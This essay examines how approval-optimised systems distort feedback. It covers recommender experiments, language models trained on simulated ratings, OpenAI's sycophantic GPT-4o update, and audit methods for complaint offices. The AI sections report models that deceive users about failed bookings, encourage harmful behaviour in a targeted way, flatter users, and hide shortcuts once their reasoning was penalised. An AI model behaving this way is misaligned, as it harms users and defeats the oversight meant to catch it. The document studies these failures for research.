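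Rankings can also change people's opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions towards conservative positions. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, so a platform might not be able to undo the effect by restoring the old feed. The change in opinions could have been a side effect of showing people posts they were likely to click on, and the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change opinions because doing so raised engagement.

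### A recommender that changes its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether software would learn to change people's preferences when this raised its reward. In their simulation, a program recommends 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing article the program recommends raises the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, to a maximum of 75 per cent.

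Nobody gave the program this last rule, but it learned to exploit it. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly recommended articles from the user's own side. A simplified calculation shows why this pays. If ten right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance to the maximum, the program can expect

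10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks

but it would get only 30 × 0.4 = 12 by recommending left-wing articles throughout.

The program did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because it couldn't polarize them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so their result shows that a learning program can discover such an effect if it exists, but not that real readers would respond this way. A much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for a third of the session and then sticking to the most successful source. A good score therefore didn't require tampering, yet repeated training kept producing it.

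They say a program exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes recommendations it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. The experiment on X can't show whether X's ranking does this, because nobody knows what the ranking would have looked like in such a world.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in language models. The researchers trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

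They used four settings:

| What the user wanted | What the trained model learned to do |
|---|---|
| To talk about a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
| Answers to political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |
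| Help with booking a trip | Hide the fact that the booking had failed |

The booking assistant most resembles a complaints desk. Its booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to rate the assistant badly when it told them about the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A chatbot that couldn't order a pipe repair might likewise learn to say that a crew was coming, or that the leak wasn't worth reporting.

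In the setting where users talked about their problems, the researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent would, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 conversations chosen at random could easily miss this, because there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them would involve a susceptible user.

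The safeguards only partly worked. Ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but they did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then no longer learned to lie about bookings, but instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

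When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Penalizing such reasoning might only hide the problem. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which the company had accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

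Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated users were unrealistic, especially those who gave better ratings after trying something harmful. They also found that training over longer conversations was too unstable to increase harmful behaviour. The experiment therefore mainly shows that models can learn to exploit ratings within one or two exchanges, not that they can plan to change someone over months.

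### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic: it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

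The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and started to withdraw it three days after completing the launch. OpenAI's staff had chosen the version that users liked, repeating the training software's mistake.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Neither account shows how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the figures looked good. The second promise may matter more, because Williams and colleagues found that standard sycophancy tests often missed what their models had learned.

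The withdrawn update also sometimes fuelled users' anger, so a system that learns to win approval won't necessarily calm people down. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs-up ratings might tell a resident with brown tap water that the mayor is corrupt, while one rewarded for lower complaint numbers would be more likely to learn to talk the resident out of writing to the mayor.

### Which version of a person to satisfy

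People can recognize flattery and object to it, but someone whose preferences have changed may be sincerely pleased with the result. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether an AI system should then follow the person's judgment from before the change or after it.

Their simplest example has a man called Bob, who can be in one of two states of mind. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, he values being shown one at −100. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values being shown another at +100. If doing nothing to the original Bob is worth 0, and the system adds up his judgments as he makes them, showing him conspiracy theories for n steps is worth

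−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This comes to 0 for two steps, 100 for three and 800 for ten. From the third step on, the system does better by changing Bob than by leaving him alone, although he would have refused the change at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and each has a serious weakness.

| What the system maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
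| Bob's judgment at each moment | It turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps |
| His judgment at the end | It changes him even if it has only one step |
| His judgment at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one even when he changes his mind |
| The judgments he would have made without the system | It can't help him improve on them, and may still influence him if they favour it |
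| His judgment at each moment, but only if his views develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| His judgment of the next step alone | It may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, and can't plan |
| The judgment of a version of him that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose that version, and the system may still change him into someone else |
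| A result that every version of him prefers to having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI system that serves a person's original preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he was miserable.

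The system's planning horizon matters too. Suppose that residents with two hours of water a day rate the city 3 out of 10 every month. A campaign to make them accept the shortage would irritate them for a month, when they would rate it 1, and then raise their ratings to 7. Repairs would mean six months of roadworks at 2, followed by ratings of 9. If the system can't do both, its total ratings would be:

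| | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 36 | 72 |
| Campaign | 1 | 78 | 162 |
| Repair the pipes | 2 | 66 | 174 |

A system that looked one month ahead would do nothing, one that looked a year ahead would run the campaign, and one that looked two years ahead would repair the pipes. The campaign and the repairs have equal totals at 18 months.

Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and a change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the average reward after changing the person is higher than the best average available without changing them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose to change them. The city's system doesn't meet this condition when repairs are available, because repaired pipes eventually earn 9 a month and acceptance only 7. If it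 had no authority over the pipes, it could earn at most 3 a month without the campaign, and planning further ahead would never lead it to stop campaigning.

### Denying credit for changed minds

A designer could try to remove the reward for changing people. In the city, the designer could survey residents before the system started work and score it by those answers from then on. Two hours of water would always earn a 3, even if residents later said they were delighted with it.

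Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss a version of this that would reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's preferences instead of the user's actual clicks. They point out that the model could go out of date, so someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political articles. In the city, residents might learn that their water was making them ill and lower their rating from 3 to 1, but the system would still be rewarded for a 3.

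The city could instead keep some districts off the system and use their current ratings to estimate what everyone would have thought without it. That estimate would reflect news about illness. But those districts might differ from the rest in other ways, and their residents could hear about the campaign from friends elsewhere. The system would also get no credit for changing minds honestly, for example by publishing a test that showed a well was safe.

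It's also hard to define what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system could do nothing, but concede that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice. A water office that did nothing would let its pipes decay, so even a poor system could look good by comparison.

Kasirzadeh and Evans explain that several methods for stopping a program from tampering with its own reward don't transfer to recommender systems. These methods require that people's hidden preferences have no effect on what the program observes next, but a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on those preferences.

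Even a perfect correction for changed preferences would do nothing about a chatbot that leaves people's preferences alone and merely discourages them from complaining.

### From a chatbot to an administrator

An AI administrator would learn to influence residents in this way only if their reactions shaped its later behaviour. A city might buy a finished model to handle complaints and never train it on the results. But the ministry could create a similar pressure by trying different versions in different districts and keeping the one that received the fewest complaints.

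The amount of feedback also matters. Williams and colleagues generated about 128,000 opening situations for their experiments, though they may not have needed so many. A city that receives 540 complaints a month would take almost 20 years to collect that number, but a company that sold the same chatbot to 200 such cities could do it in little more than a month.

The system must also gain more approval by influencing residents than by fixing the problem. That is most likely when it can talk to residents but can't send out repair crews, or when the ministry judges it before repairs have had time to work. A system with a budget and enough time might gain the most approval by repairing the pipes.

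Some evidence weighs against expecting strong effects. The clearest cases of learned manipulation involve simulated people, whose weaknesses the researchers chose. Stray and colleagues note that experiments that changed how Facebook and Instagram feeds worked, including one that restored chronological order, found no effect on polarization. The test of covert persuasion about basic income also had little effect, even though its designers were trying to change opinions. But these studies measured average effects on political attitudes, and a system could lower a complaint count by learning which few residents were easy to discourage.

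Carroll and colleagues think their model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole society, but they leave that to future work. Residents also talk to each other and can check their own taps, so some lies are hard to sustain. The city could therefore ask for ratings on Friday, after residents know whether a crew came on Thursday. That would remove the reward for falsely promising a crew, but not the reward for convincing residents that no crew could have come.

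## What governments stop learning when complaint is suppressed

Residents who believe no repair crew could come have little reason to report a burst pipe. When they stop calling, the complaint count falls, and the water office loses the reports that showed it where to dig.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation loses money and its managers learn that something is wrong, but not what. People who complain can say what is wrong, but managers can ignore them more easily. People who feel loyal to an organisation are more likely to try complaining before they leave.

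Hirschman started by asking why Nigeria's state railway didn't improve when it was losing business to lorries, even on journeys of hundreds of miles. He reasoned that the railway could count on public money, so losing customers hardly hurt it. The customers who switched to lorries were also the ones who would have complained most loudly, and without that alternative they might have fought for a better railway.

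The same thing could happen in the hypothetical city. Suppose 1,000 households in a district have bad water and file 400 complaints a month, 300 of which come from the 100 most demanding households. If those 100 pay for private wells, complaints fall by 75 per cent, but the number of households with bad water falls by only 10 per cent. The other 900 also lose the help of the neighbours who knew how to get a story into the newspaper.

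Managers may be glad to see people who might complain leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer a way out to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". Similarly, East Germany refused in 1976 to let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann return from a concert tour in the West.

By Hirschman's reasoning, which assumes complaining is safe, people who can't leave can be expected to complain more because they have no other way to get better service. A government that closes the border and also punishes complaints sees neither departures nor complaints, so it can't easily tell whether quiet citizens are loyal, resigned or afraid.

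### How a calm public can turn within days

People engage in preference falsification when the political views they express in public differ from the ones they hold in private. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses this idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards and punishments for taking that side and the discomfort of hiding what they think. The rewards and punishments depend on how many others have taken the same side. People ignore the chance of changing the government, since one person's choice hardly affects it.

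Each person therefore has a threshold, the size of opposition at which joining it becomes better than pretending to support the government. Take an invented town of 1,000 adults who all privately want the mayor to resign. Ten of them protest every day whatever happens. The others join once they have seen enough people protesting the day before:

| Number of people | Protesters they need to have seen |
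|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 150 | 50 |
| 800 | 200 |

The protest stays at ten people, and the mayor's office might reasonably conclude that 99 per cent of the town is content. Then the police arrest a popular teacher, and ten of the 40 people in the second group become angry enough to join after seeing only ten protesters. The next day 20 people protest, the day after that 50, then 200, then all 1,000. Nobody's opinion of the mayor's policies has changed, and only ten people have become bolder.

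Kuran's historical cases show that even well-informed people may fail to foresee a revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

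The theory is better at explaining why revolutions surprise people than at predicting them. Nobody can observe the thresholds in advance, and a town where the other 990 people really were content would also have had ten protesters a day. So where protesting is dangerous, a small protest is weak evidence that people are content, but it isn't evidence that a revolt is coming.

### Leipzig in 1989

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt, which the government put down by force. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* From 25 September, people demonstrated there on 13 consecutive Mondays. More than 300,000 turned out on 6 November, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans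 Rebel?* (1997). The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets the Leipzig demonstrations as a way for people to learn from each other's behaviour. Large crowds revealed how bad the regime was, and it could not survive once everyone knew. In her theory, a crowd has the most effect when it is larger than people expected and includes moderates. Onlookers might have learned much more from a march by fifty dentists than from one by fifty known dissidents. The crowds shrank after the demonstrations stopped revealing anything new.

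Kuran puts more weight on fear. His later article *Now out of Never* argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. Turnout figures can't separate his account from Lohmann's, because a bigger crowd both makes protest safer and reveals more about what people think.

Lohmann also shows that the same grievance can produce very different amounts of protest. In her example, ten people would each gain 1 if at least three of them revolted. Each would lose something by joining, an amount known only to that person and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If everyone responds sensibly to what they expect the others to do, the chance that any one person joins can settle at 0, 3.6 or 28 per cent. A government that saw nobody protest therefore could not conclude that the grievance was milder than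 in a group where some people did.

She built the example to dispute the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who holds that the protesters overestimated their own influence. He replied that her formal model is unrealistic and that surveys are a better guide to protesters' attitudes. Her objection to his main survey seems fair, though. It asked people in Leipzig to recall how much influence they had thought they had, but it was conducted at the end of 1990, when everyone already knew the protests had worked.

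Hirschman returned to his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). East Germans had mostly experienced emigration and protest as alternatives, but in 1989 large numbers fled to West Germany while others marched, and together they brought the government down. This combination may be rare, since few governments have a richer neighbour that speaks the same language and accepts their citizens as its own.

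East Germany knew something about what its people thought. A youth research institute in Leipzig polled young people anonymously, usually in samples of more than 1,000. Farrell (2023) notes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that autocracies often restrict such polls to officials, because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public find out.

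### Whether repression makes a ruler less safe

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu is often cited as an example. In December 1989 he was jeered by a crowd that his own party had assembled to hear him speak, and he was dead within four days.

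Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that repression also protects a ruler directly, because police already on the payroll can stop a revolt more cheaply. Their model includes both this protection and the ruler's loss of information. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular ruler sometimes sees it too, and more often in a more repressive country, because people are afraid to show their dislike. The ruler then decides whether to pay to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. He falls only if he is unpopular, hasn't mobilised and faces a challenge.

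If the crowd jeers, the ruler knows that he must mobilise. The dilemma can arise only when it cheers. Suppose both sides start out thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that he is popular, the opposition acts if it is more than 50 per cent sure that he isn't, and staying in power is worth 1 to him. With some invented levels of repression, the model gives these results after a cheering crowd:

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler hears cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Outcome |
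|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 77% | The opposition stays at home, so he doesn't need to mobilise |
| Moderate | 80% | 45% | Mobilising would cost 0.7, so he takes the risk and the opposition challenges him |
| High | 95% | 41% | Mobilising costs only 0.1, so he does it, though 41% of the time he didn't need to |

A ruler who represses little faces no dilemma. The moderately repressive ruler loses power 55 per cent of the time. The highly repressive ruler knows the least about his own popularity but is safe, which contradicts Wintrobe's conclusion. Low repression isn't always best for a ruler, because an unpopular one is more likely to hear jeers and needs more resources to mobilise.

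The ruler can ease the dilemma by holding an election he might lose. In the moderate case, suppose a popular ruler always wins the election and an unpopular ruler wins five times in six. A victory then raises the chance that he is popular to 50 per cent, which is just enough to keep the opposition at home. His chance of surviving without mobilising rises from 45 to 91 per cent. The published version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), notes that managing information this way can allow a ruler to be more repressive.

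The model gives a good answer to whether repression endangers rulers, but it is less useful for judging whether they can govern well, because its ruler only needs to know whether he is popular. A voter whose water is brown and a voter whose land officials have taken would both vote against him, and he could not learn from the result that one wants a new water pipe and the other wants their land back.

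### Letting some complaints through

China's government has tried to keep receiving detailed information. Its censors leave much criticism online but remove posts that could lead to collective action. King, Pan and Roberts found this pattern in 2013 by downloading posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors reached them and checking which ones disappeared. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), this lets the central government use the internet to monitor the country without letting it become a "liberation technology".

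This tolerance has limits and may have narrowed. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) describes a WeChat user who reported that a private joke to a colleague about immortality never arrived. This was in September 2025, after a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. The joke didn't call on anyone to gather, but censors may never have tolerated jokes about the top leader, so the incident doesn't show that they now remove ordinary complaints about local officials.

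Street protests can also inform the central government. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) that China's leaders gain from tolerating small protests over economic matters such as unpaid wages. Protesting takes time and carries some risk, so protesters probably have a serious grievance, and their protests can also expose corrupt local officials. Protest would be a poorer guide to who was suffering most if it were completely safe, but if it were too dangerous, only people with revolutionary aims might bother. Relying on protests also misses people with serious grievances who can't afford to lose a day's pay.

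Answering residents' letters is a gentler way for governments to learn about grievances. For *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (2017), Distelhorst and Hou posed as residents, such as migrant workers and recent graduates, and sent 1,225 requests to the online "Mayor's Mailboxes" of Chinese cities in 2012 and 2013. The offices gave helpful answers to 43 per cent, a higher rate than several studies had found for elected representatives in democracies. Offices were more helpful where industry and services dominated the economy and where there was more unrest.

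Distelhorst and Hou explain that mayors' offices answer citizens' letters because the government needs people to volunteer information. People write only if they expect an answer, so an office that ignores them gradually stops hearing from them. Letters also suit a government that fears crowds, since each person writes alone and from a distance. But the letters in the study only asked for information, such as how to apply for welfare. A clerk can answer that kind of question in minutes, whereas a letter about stolen land might accuse the clerk's boss. In the Chinese petition system, local officials often hid such complaints from the central government.

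### Software that learns from frightened people

The political scientist Eddie Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, especially during political crises. His study tests part of the idea that a government could suppress public complaints and still use software to work out what people think. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity.

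Censorship software learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts. When people are afraid, they write fewer unacceptable posts or disguise them with puns, so the software has less to learn from. In a crisis they write what they had been holding back, and the software fails to recognise it. Training on more posts from the same frightened people hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users had censored themselves less, helped considerably.

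Law thinks the foreign data is less useful, because people abroad write about politics differently and don't use the same coded language. He reports that Chinese platforms still need human censors for ambiguous posts. Newer language models, trained on text from around the world, probably decode puns much better than the software Yang tested, but they still can't detect complaints that people never wrote.

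Yang studied how well software censors, not how well it measures discontent, which may be harder. A censor can remove a slogan about water without knowing how many people agree with it, but a ministry deciding where to lay pipes needs to know.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a tradeoff in software that predicts who is dangerous. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a new grievance. In one of the paper's examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat.

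If better software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce ten false alarms instead of 10,000, so their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic goes too far. Their stronger argument is that people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and that local officials adjust the data to suit their superiors.

The arithmetic also depends on threats being rare. Bad water isn't rare in a district where 300 of every 1,000 households have it, so false alarms need not overwhelm a system that estimates how common a problem is. Such a system would have more trouble with Yang's problem, which is that people have stopped mentioning the bad water.

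Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten control, provoke a backlash and then loosen it abruptly. Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. Health apps gave people a colour code that could confine them to their homes, and in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from protesting about their frozen savings. Nationwide protests followed in November, and the government announced a sweeping relaxation on 7 December. The episode shows a government changing course only after public protests, but it is weaker evidence about prediction errors because the Henan officials seem to have misused the codes deliberately.

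### What surveillance can and can't supply

Some writers expect governments to learn through surveillance what they would otherwise learn from complaints. The historian Yuval Harari, whom Farrell quotes and disagrees with, argued that concentrating all information in one place handicapped autocracies in the twentieth century but could become their decisive advantage. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes AI as turning China's system of control into a "precision instrument". *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) adds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

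The case for AI surveillance is good when the task is to identify people. Research by the economist David Yang suggests that police surveillance data gave Chinese companies an advantage in facial recognition, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI works well for finding people the state already suspects. A ruler may also be able to stay in power without understanding the public, as the highly repressive ruler does in Gehlbach and colleagues' model.

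Monitoring can also find problems that nobody has reported. A pressure sensor can detect a burst pipe before anyone phones, and clinic records can reveal an outbreak of stomach illness among people who don't know their water is contaminated. A city that installed sensors would depend less on which residents had the time or courage to complain.

| What the city wants to know | What monitoring can supply | What needs a willing complainant |
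|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Low pressure, contaminated samples, unusual illness | Problems that nobody thought to measure |
| Who is affected? | Addresses on the failing pipe | Who suffers most, such as someone who can't carry buckets |
| Who is at fault? | Maintenance and payment records | A cash bribe, or a threat made in private |
| What would put it right? | The cost and effect of each repair | Which remedy people would accept, and what they think they are owed |
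| Are the records honest? | Conflicts between one record and another | Evidence against the officials who control the records |

Suppose an inspector reconnects households only if they pay him in cash, then records each job as a routine repair. The pressure sensors would show good service. A household could report him, but it probably won't if the report goes to his department or if the last person who complained lost her job. The city might learn about the bribes by listening to phone calls, until residents found out and stopped mentioning them on the phone. The city would then depend again on someone being willing to come forward.

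## How to test whether calm reflects redress

Two invented districts, Riverside and Hillside, used to record 400 complaints a month about water. Since the national ministry set a target for complaints two years ago, each has cut them by 40 per cent, to 240. Each also reports that 95 per cent of complainants are satisfied. The ministry sends an auditor to find out whether either district has fixed its water supply. The auditor takes six steps:

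1. Find out who gains from a lower figure and who records it.
2. Inspect a random sample of closed cases.
3. Check the other places where complaints could have gone.
4. Compare what people say anonymously with what they say to officials who know their names.
5. Give some complainants the full facts before asking for their view.
6. Look for sudden changes when the target began.

### Who gains and who keeps the record

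In both districts the manager earns a bonus if complaints fall. Riverside's own clerks log the complaints and phone people afterwards to ask if they are satisfied. In Hillside, a call centre that answers to the ministry does both jobs. Someone in Riverside therefore has a reason to lower the figures and the means to do it, though this doesn't prove that the figures are false.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The records of a complaints office with a seven-day deadline may show a similar pattern. If the office closes hundreds of cases in the last hour of the seventh day, the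 auditor should inspect those first.

To test whether clerks record what they receive, the auditor can run an audit experiment, in which researchers randomly vary one feature of the requests they send to an office and compare the responses. Pan ran such an experiment in China with requests for help with welfare, some of which threatened collective action. Volunteers could report 200 real leaks and mention in a random half of the reports that they know how to appeal. Suppose that Riverside's clerks log 80 of the 100 reports that mention an appeal and 60 of the 100 that don't. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 32, so the clerks very probably treat the two groups differently.

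When volunteers report real leaks, crews don't go out for nothing, and the auditor can check later whether the leak has stopped. The experiment can therefore measure redress, whereas those that only ask for information, such as Distelhorst and Hou's letters to Chinese mayors' offices, measure only replies. But clerks who recognise the volunteers' reports may handle them unusually well. Volunteers also have less to fear than residents, so the experiment can't measure how many people never dare to complain.

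### Inspecting closed cases

For each district, the auditor draws 200 cases at random from all those closed in the past year. The sample has to include cases that clerks marked as duplicates, withdrawn or "enquiries", because an office could otherwise hide its failures under those labels. District staff don't learn the addresses until after the inspectors visit, so they can't send a crew to fix problems beforehand.

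The fault remains in 130 of the 200 Riverside cases (65 per cent) and in 30 of the Hillside cases (15 per cent). A 95 per cent interval for a share p in a sample of n is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 58 to 72 per cent for Riverside and 10 to 20 per cent for Hillside. Two hundred cases are plenty when districts differ this much. If the results had been 40 and 33 per cent, the auditor could not have ruled out chance.

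If Riverside's 95 per cent satisfaction rate holds for these same people, and 65 per cent of them still had the fault, then at least 60 per cent (65 + 95 − 100) were satisfied even though nobody had fixed it. They may have liked the clerk, believed a promise or been afraid to complain about the people phoning them.

An independent call centre can cheaply check on many people when inspectors can't visit every case. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this in the Indian state of Telangana, which distributed cheques to 5.7 million farmers in 2018. The government told about a quarter of the state's local agricultural officers, selected at random, that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers and report on how the officers had done. In their areas, the number of farmers who never received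 their money was 7.8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Nearly all the cheques had gone out before anyone saw the reports, so the officers seem to have worked harder because they expected the calls. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

What the farmers said on the phone matched bank records 88.6 per cent of the time. Suppose that call-backs in the two districts are equally accurate, and that people are as likely to report a fixed fault as unfixed as the other way round. If t is the true share of faults that remain, the calls will find

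0.886 × t + 0.114 × (1 − t)

This comes to 62 per cent in Riverside and 23 per cent in Hillside, instead of 65 and 15. The error makes a bad district look slightly better and a good one look worse. Muralidharan and colleagues consider their phone data reliable enough to identify officers who need prompting, but perhaps not for serious personnel decisions unless several rounds give similar results. The government also had phone numbers for only about 60 per cent of the farmers. Officers didn't appear to favour those farmers, but in another programme they might.

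Closed cases and call-backs to complainants both leave out people who never complained. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that people registered only 8,292 complaints about India's subsidised food programme between 2012 and 2016, although it serves hundreds of millions of people and 32 per cent of its supplies did not reach the intended recipients. The auditor should therefore also test the water in randomly chosen homes that have not complained.

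### Where else the complaints went

Appeals have risen by 30 per cent in Riverside, from 20 a month to 26, and fallen by 35 per cent in Hillside, from 20 to 13. Since both districts now record fewer complaints, the auditor should also work out how many appeals there are for each complaint:

| | Before the target | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 20 / 400 = 5.0% | 26 / 240 = 10.8% |
| Hillside | 20 / 400 = 5.0% | 13 / 240 = 5.4% |

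Riverside's appeal rate has more than doubled. Hillside's has hardly changed, so the fall in its appeals is about what we would expect from fewer complaints. That fall is consistent with redress but doesn't show that Hillside handles individual complaints better than it used to.

An office can also suppress appeals, for instance by not telling people they can appeal. Court cases, letters to newspapers and calls to councillors are harder for it to control. The auditor can also count repeat complaints from the same address and look for signs of exit, such as new private wells or rising sales of bottled water. Each of these has other possible causes. Bottled water sales rise in hot summers, for example, so the auditor should compare both districts with places that had the same weather.

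### Asking people who may be afraid

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when they have someone in mind who might care about the answer, think that person could learn it, believe they know which answer that person wants, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A Riverside resident who gets a call from the district's clerk about a leak could easily meet all four conditions. An anonymous survey by an outside firm is meant to remove the second, but residents have to believe that it is anonymous.

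Who else is present at a survey interview also matters. In *Reticence or Theatrics?*, Li used about 100,000 responses to a Chinese household survey and found that people tended to overstate their trust in local officials when one was there. Refusals to answer can also be informative. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people skip questions about the regime with how often they skip harmless political ones. An auditor could make this comparison with almost any existing survey at hardly any cost, though people also skip questions they don't understand.

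A list experiment goes further by hiding each person's answer even from the interviewer. Blair and colleagues explain the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Interviewers read one group a list of four ordinary campaign events, such as politicians putting up posters nearby, and asked how many had happened to them, but not which. A second group heard the same list plus "you received money from a party or politician". Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who had received money. For a third group, the fifth item was having voted for someone because of money. The list gave a clearly higher figure for this item than direct questioning did, so some people had probably hidden it when asked outright.

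This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 2,000 people, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for a typical direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question. Comparing two groups is even harder, because a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points.

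Blair and colleagues also compared list experiments with direct questions across 30 years of studies. The distortion was typically under 10 points, but people substantially overstated their support for authoritarian regimes. (Anyone who wants the exact averages should take them from the article's summary table, because *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten numbers in the text around it.)

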